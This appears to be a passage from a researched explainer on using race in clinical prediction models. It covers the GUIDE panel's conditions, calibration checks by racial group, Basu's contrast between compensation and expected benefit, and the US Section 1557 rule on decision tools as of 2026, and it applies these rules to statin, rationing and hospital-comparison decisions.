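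The three conditions are less demanding than they sound. In a database of a million patients, almost any association is statistically robust. Whether race meets the independence condition depends on which other facts developers try to obtain. Income is easy to ask about, but hospitals rarely record it, so race may meet the condition when a team uses existing records and fail it when a team interviews patients. Even a team that asks about income may end up with race in its model if its measure of income is crude.

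The condition about changing decisions is easy to meet, because some patients are always close to a treatment threshold. In Coots and colleagues' calculations, including race changed 2% to 5% of decisions about statins, breast cancer drugs and lung scans, but the average benefit was tiny. Ladin and colleagues acknowledge this work and say that race-free models may often be preferable even where race improves accuracy. A model that meets all three conditions may therefore include race but does not have to.

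GUIDE asks developers to check for label bias, but not to find out why race predicts the outcome. Ladin and colleagues think developers can often do this check without knowing the cause, because knowing the likely direction of the error may be enough. For example, doctors probably miss more cases of diabetes in Black patients, which would make the recorded racial gap too small.

This reasoning works for diabetes but not for every tool. In the American Heart Association's heart failure score, Black patients had lower recorded risk, but selective access to specialist care could have produced that difference. A developer who checked only the direction of underdiagnosis could miss this problem.

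### Testing a model in each racial group

The panel wants developers to report how well a model performs in each racial group, whether or not it uses race. Ladin and colleagues point out that a new race-free model can perform well overall while its predictions become much worse for a small group. They regret that the developers of some recently revised calculators, including those for kidney function, childhood urinary infections and birth after caesarean, did not show calibration by group.

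Developers can also mislead themselves by choosing the wrong measure. Ladin and colleagues simulated two million patients in two groups, in which 7.1% and 13.0% of people had the outcome. They then tested the formula that had generated the outcomes, so its risk estimates were correct by design. Even so, with a 10% risk cut-off, the formula identified 78% of the cases in the higher-risk group but only 42% in the other.

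Fewer people in a low-risk group have estimates above any given cut-off, so a correct formula misses a larger share of that group's cases. A hospital that compared the shares of missed cases would conclude that the formula discriminated against the low-risk group. The panel therefore prefers measures that do not depend on how common the outcome is, such as calibration and the area under the curve.

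GUIDE also asks developers who consider using race to publish their reasons and the likely harms and benefits. Doctors and health systems should tell patients when a model uses race, for example by saying that the estimate takes into account their age, sex and race. Those who use models to ration care should keep checking how the care is distributed and let people appeal.

The panel did not directly address separate standards of normal for different races, so its conditions do not settle the dispute over lung function equations. An equation that predicts the lung volume of healthy Black volunteers more accurately would meet all three conditions, even if pollution had reduced their lung volume. Ladin and colleagues also say their conclusions reflect American circumstances and may not apply in other countries.

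### Three harms from using race

Ladin and colleagues list three possible harms of using race in a prediction model:

- **It breaks the anticlassification principle.** Many people think that nobody should decide anything about a person on the basis of race, however accurate the result. Some European countries, including France and the Netherlands, restrict the collection of data on race or ethnicity, which also makes disparities harder to study.
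- **It racialises medicine.** A race term may seem to support the old belief that races differ by nature, even if its developers reject that belief.
- **It may undermine trust.** Studies have found that Black patients distrust the medical profession more than White patients do, and some have experienced racism from doctors.

The panel admits that it knows of no direct evidence that race in prediction models damages trust. The studies of doctors and students are also only indirect evidence that race terms encourage a belief in biological difference. The objection to using race on principle does not depend on such evidence, and better data could not answer it.

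Some of these harms do not depend on the size of the race term. A model that adjusts a Black patient's estimate by half a point breaks the anticlassification principle as much as one that doubles the estimate. Small gains in accuracy are therefore a weak reason to use race, because the objection on principle still applies in full.

### Compensating for disadvantage or maximising benefit

The health economist Anirban Basu argues that whether a model should use race depends on the model's purpose. In *Use of race in clinical algorithms* (*Science Advances*, 2023), he distinguishes models that compensate people for disadvantage from models that allocate care by expected benefit. These two purposes can favour different patients.

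Suppose a clinic has one course of a preventive drug left. Patient 1 has a 15% risk of a heart attack, but years without a doctor have caused damage that the drug cannot reverse, so it would lower the risk by only 2.5 percentage points. Patient 2 has a 12% risk, which the drug would lower by 4 percentage points. Treating patient 2 would bring the greater benefit, but a clinic may treat patient 1 to make up for past disadvantage.

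The hidden cause matters much more to the second clinic. If patient 1's extra risk came from an inherited condition instead of poor access to care, there would be no argument for compensation. The first clinic needs to know the cause only if it affects how well the drug works. A race term gives neither clinic the information it needs, because it doesn't show why a patient's risk is higher or whether the treatment will help.

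Race is also an inaccurate way to direct compensation. In the worked example of hardship, giving priority to everyone in group B would include 80 people without hardship and leave out 160 people with it. Asking people directly about hardship would usually be more accurate, even if some answers were wrong.

This objection is weaker if the disadvantage is racism itself. A well-paid Black patient may have had worse care than a White patient with the same income, and a question about income would not reveal it. The California birth records, in which high incomes gave Black families little visible protection, suggest this is a real possibility. Developers could ask about discrimination directly, but people may not know when a doctor has treated them differently.

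Ladin and colleagues include Basu's work among formal approaches that are based on equal opportunity and try to avoid treating people differently by race. They object that such approaches depend on knowing causes, which researchers can rarely learn from ordinary care data without strong assumptions. They add that a complex model may infer race even without a race input. They prefer to judge a model by its observable results, including the total benefit and how it is shared.

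This is a sound objection to using causal rules as a routine test, but causes still matter. A health system that wants to reduce disparities has to decide which ones are unfair, and that usually depends on how they arose.

### The National Academies on race in research

The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, conclude in *Rethinking Race and Ethnicity in Biomedical Research* (2025) that researchers should never rely on race or ethnicity "as a causal explanation for individual health outcomes". The report adds that race and ethnicity alone do not capture the many things that contribute to health. Race is therefore not an adequate measure of poverty or pollution.

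Researchers still need to record race to study inequities and meet legal requirements, so the committee does not want them to stop. It asks them to consider at each stage of a study whether using race is appropriate, and to explain their reasoning when they publish (Lowry, 2024, *New Report Calls for Changes to How Biomedical Research Uses Race*).

The recommendations apply to research rather than to calculators in clinics, but most calculators begin as research. They also do not rule out using race for prediction. A diabetes model with a race term can estimate a Black patient's risk without explaining it, but a doctor who told the patient "your risk is higher because you are Black" would be treating race as the cause, which the committee rejects. This distinction is easier to make in written guidance than in a short appointment.

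Hernandez-Boussard, Siddique and colleagues (2023), in *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making*, recommend that tools for doctors take account of structural racism and social determinants of health. They call this approach "race-aware", meaning that it considers racism and its effects instead of using race as a stand-in for biology. Developers will find this advice hard to follow because, as described earlier, hospitals rarely record social conditions and neighbourhood scores describe individuals badly.

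### Why some societies kept race

Horsfall and colleagues report that obstetrics and nephrology moved quickly to remove race by 2021 because the biological justification was especially weak in those fields. Other groups warned that removing a strong predictor could widen disparities. Adibi and Sadatsafavi found that societies that kept race in the thoracic surgery and fracture calculators made the same argument about accuracy.

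Under Vyas and colleagues' rule, the thoracic surgeons' inability to explain the association would be enough to reject the race term. It would not be enough under GUIDE, where the question is whether the term can change a decision. In the low-risk bypass example, the race term raised the estimated risk of death by about a fifth, or one extra predicted death per 1,060 operations. Few patients who need a bypass would refuse it because of that difference.

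The same relative increase would matter more to a very ill patient. If it raised an estimate from 8% to 9.5%, a surgeon who was already hesitating might decide not to operate. The race term therefore has its greatest influence on the patients for whom an error would be most serious. If the term partly reflects worse hospital care for Black patients, a patient's true risk depends on the hospital, and the calculator may lead a surgeon to decide against an operation that a good hospital could do safely.

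The race term that FRAX, the fracture calculator, applied to Black women is much larger, and removing it would more than double their estimates. If their risk really is as low as FRAX estimated, doctors would then offer many of them drugs they did not need. If the term is wrong, it has kept some women from treatment that would have prevented a fracture. Accuracy is a serious reason to keep the term, provided that the developers can show that the lower risk still holds in current records and does not come from missed fractures.

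Neither GUIDE nor the societies' argument about accuracy justifies keeping a race term indefinitely. The surgeons' data come from past patients, and the gap may narrow or widen as care changes. A society that keeps race could reasonably set a date to refit the model and test whether newly available social data make the term unnecessary.

### The American rule on decision tools

American hospitals also have to consider Section 1557 of the 2010 Affordable Care Act, which prohibits discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. In 2024 the US Department of Health and Human Services issued a rule that applies this ban to the tools doctors use to make decisions.

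The federal rule 45 CFR 92.210 (eCFR, *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities*, 2024) prohibits hospitals, clinics and insurers from discriminating through their use of "patient care decision support tools". They must also make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure race or another protected trait, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool they identify. The requirements to make these efforts took effect on 1 May 2025.

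The definition covers any tool that supports clinical decisions, automated or not, so it includes paper formulas as well as machine-learning programs. In the Federal Register (2024), HHS called race a "highly suspect" input, in contrast to age, which more often has a sound clinical purpose. It named several kinds of tool whose use might discriminate by race, including those for cardiac surgery, fracture risk, birth after caesarean and lung function. The developers of some of these tools had defended including race on grounds of accuracy.

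HHS did not ban race terms. It said it would judge each case on its facts and consider the hospital's size, whether the hospital had used the tool as the developer intended, and whether it had a process for evaluating its tools. A hospital that still used the race-adjusted kidney equation could comply by switching to the race-free one. Tools that identify and address health disparities remain lawful as long as using them is not itself prohibited discrimination.

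Hospitals must look for calculators that ask for race. According to the Federal Register, Section 1557 also prohibits discrimination through a proxy, but hospitals do not have to search for every input that measures race indirectly, such as postcode or insurance. They should still be careful with tools known to use such inputs. These rules give hospitals a reason to choose models that omit race, even when those models treat groups less equally, as the algorithm that predicted the cost of care did.

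The rule also requires less openness than GUIDE recommends. Many commenters on the draft wanted hospitals to tell patients which algorithms they used, because patients who do not know about a tool cannot complain about it. HHS called disclosure good practice but declined to require it, citing the cost and how often hospitals change their tools.

### The rule in late 2026

The rule on decision tools remains in force, but its reach is less certain than it was in 2024. In October 2025, a federal court struck down the parts of the wider regulation that expanded sex discrimination to include gender identity. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) confirmed that the other provisions still apply, and HHS said in June 2026 that it would keep enforcing the protections against racial discrimination.

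Before the May 2025 deadline, the American College of Radiology reported that changing priorities, a reorganisation at HHS and the removal of online guidance had already made the department's enforcement intentions unclear. *SDOH Data as Health Care Data*, a 2026 paper on law and social information in health records, describes the regulation of Section 1557 as "in flux".

In July 2026, HHS made a larger change to its regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which prohibits racial discrimination in any programme that receives federal money. The regulations had long covered both intentional discrimination and practices with unequal effects, known as disparate impact. HHS removed liability for disparate impact, arguing that the statute covers only intentional discrimination and that the old provisions encouraged decisions based on race. It will still consider statistical disparities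 as evidence of intent.

LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026), a summary from an association of non-profit services for older people, explains that the change applies only to Title VI. But Section 1557 takes its ban on racial discrimination from Title VI and uses the same enforcement procedures. It is therefore unclear whether a tool that never uses race but has worse results for Black patients can still violate the rule on decision tools through its effects alone.

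A race term is a more obvious target under the narrower reading, because the developer put race into the formula on purpose. According to LeadingAge, the July change also deleted a provision that had let organisations give special consideration to race to reach groups they were not adequately serving. That provision might have supported a formula that gave Black patients priority for scarce treatment. The legal changes therefore make it riskier to use race to correct a disparity, and less risky to use a race-free tool that leaves the disparity in place.

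### What patients and clinicians think

Surveys suggest that most people do not share experts' discomfort with using race in calculators. In a survey of 994 adults, 75.3% were comfortable with calculators that used race, but only 47.1% were comfortable with ones that used a postcode. In an American survey of 1,750 people, 79.8% wanted calculators to use all available information.

These answers pose a problem for developers who replace race with a neighbourhood score. People may see race as an ordinary medical fact, like age or sex, and a postcode as a judgement about their wealth or an intrusion into their privacy. If so, the replacement could damage trust more than the race term did. A developer who uses an address should explain why, as GUIDE recommends for race.

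The surveys do not show that race terms are harmless. People who are comfortable with race in a calculator may assume that it measures something biological, a misunderstanding that worries critics. Support for using "all information" may also fall when people learn that an input would move them down a waiting list. And the majority view among all adults may differ from the view of the group whose estimates change most.

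Some clinicians and medical organisations that commented on the Section 1557 rule feared liability for tools they had not designed and could not inspect. One commenter wanted doctors to be liable only if a reasonable doctor would have known that the tool was likely to discriminate. The American Hospital Association asked HHS to support the appropriate use of race in clinical decisions and warned against discouraging useful algorithms.

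*Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* analysed comments that organisations submitted on bias in health algorithms. One professional body wanted more information about which algorithms use race. An insurer said that algorithms influenced almost every part of its business, from patient care to marketing. An academic organisation pointed to an organ failure score that mispredicts deaths among Black and White patients in a way likely to divert resources from Black patients.

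Patients in the surveys answered a general question about what information a calculator should use. Hospitals and doctors are responsible for the results, so they care more about evidence, liability and who loses treatment. That difference may explain why the debate over using race continues within medicine even though the public is broadly comfortable with it.

### Three decisions

The table applies the main rules to three decisions. It assumes that race improves the predictions and that nobody knows why.

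| Rule | Discussing a statin | Rationing a scarce drug | Comparing hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require a plausible cause | Leave race out | Leave race out | Leave race out |
| GUIDE | May use race if it meets the three conditions | Use race if that reduces disparities | No specific rule |
| Expected benefit | Use race | Use race | No clear answer |
| Compensation for disadvantage | Does not apply | Depends on the cause | Depends on the cause |
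| Section 1557 rule | Identify the race term and reduce the risk of discrimination | Same, with more legal risk if race gives priority | Probably does not apply |

Statins are not scarce, and a patient gains nothing from an inaccurate estimate. If Black veterans' true risk is 1.29 times what PREVENT predicts, as the study of veterans suggests, a predicted risk of 5.8% means a true risk of about 7.5%, the traditional statin threshold. Correcting the error would change the recommendation for Black veterans with predictions between 5.8% and 7.5%. By Coots and colleagues' method, each of them would gain at most 2.2 points.

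Under GUIDE, this is a reasonable case for a race term, because the error is large enough to change decisions and was found in a very large sample. The condition in doubt is that race must add information beyond other obtainable facts, since adding both race and social conditions made no material difference when Hong and colleagues tried it at Duke. A doctor can also handle the uncertainty without a race term, by telling patients just below the threshold that the estimate may be too low and asking how they feel about taking a daily pill.

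PREVENT's largest published error for Black patients is among adults in their thirties, but it matters less to this decision because their actual ten-year risk was only 1.4%. Correcting the average prediction would still leave it far below any threshold under discussion. The error would matter more if doctors used the score to decide whom to advise about smoking and blood pressure early in life.

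When race raises the estimated risk of a disadvantaged group, as it did in some states' formulas for scarce COVID-19 drugs, GUIDE and the rule of expected benefit both favour using it. They conflict when race lowers the estimate. Suppose one specialist heart bed is free. Without race, the model estimates a 10% risk of death for a Black patient and 9% for a White patient. With race, it estimates 8% and 9.5%. If the bed helps in proportion to risk, the rule of expected benefit favours using race and giving the bed to the White patient, while GUIDE's aim of reducing disparities favours leaving race out and giving it to the Black patient.

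The hidden cause matters most here. If selective access to specialist care produced the lower recorded risk, the 8% estimate is too low for most other Black patients, and the race term would deny them beds they need more than the patients who would get them. If the lower risk is real, leaving race out leads to more deaths on average. GUIDE in effect risks a less efficient allocation to avoid worsening a disparity. A health system could defend that choice, but it should present it as a choice about fairness, not as a better prediction.

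Ladin and colleagues note that a decision about what is best for one patient becomes a rationing decision when supplies run short. A hospital that used a race-aware model for statin discussions might therefore have to reconsider the race term during a statin shortage, even though the formula and the patients were the same.

When a model is used to compare hospitals, accuracy for the individual patient is not the aim, because no patient is using it to choose a treatment. The ratio of observed to expected deaths can mislead whether or not the model includes race, so evaluators do best to leave race out and report results separately for each racial group.

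GUIDE's statement that algorithms should "neither exacerbate nor ignore existing disparities" supports this approach, although the panel wrote it about allocating care. The Section 1557 rule on decision tools probably does not cover comparisons of hospitals, because it applies to tools that support clinical decisions, and HHS excluded administrative uses unrelated to patient care. A society that uses one surgical risk model both to inform discussions between patients and surgeons and to rate hospitals could therefore keep race in the version for patients, if its use meets GUIDE's conditions, and remove it from the version for hospitals.
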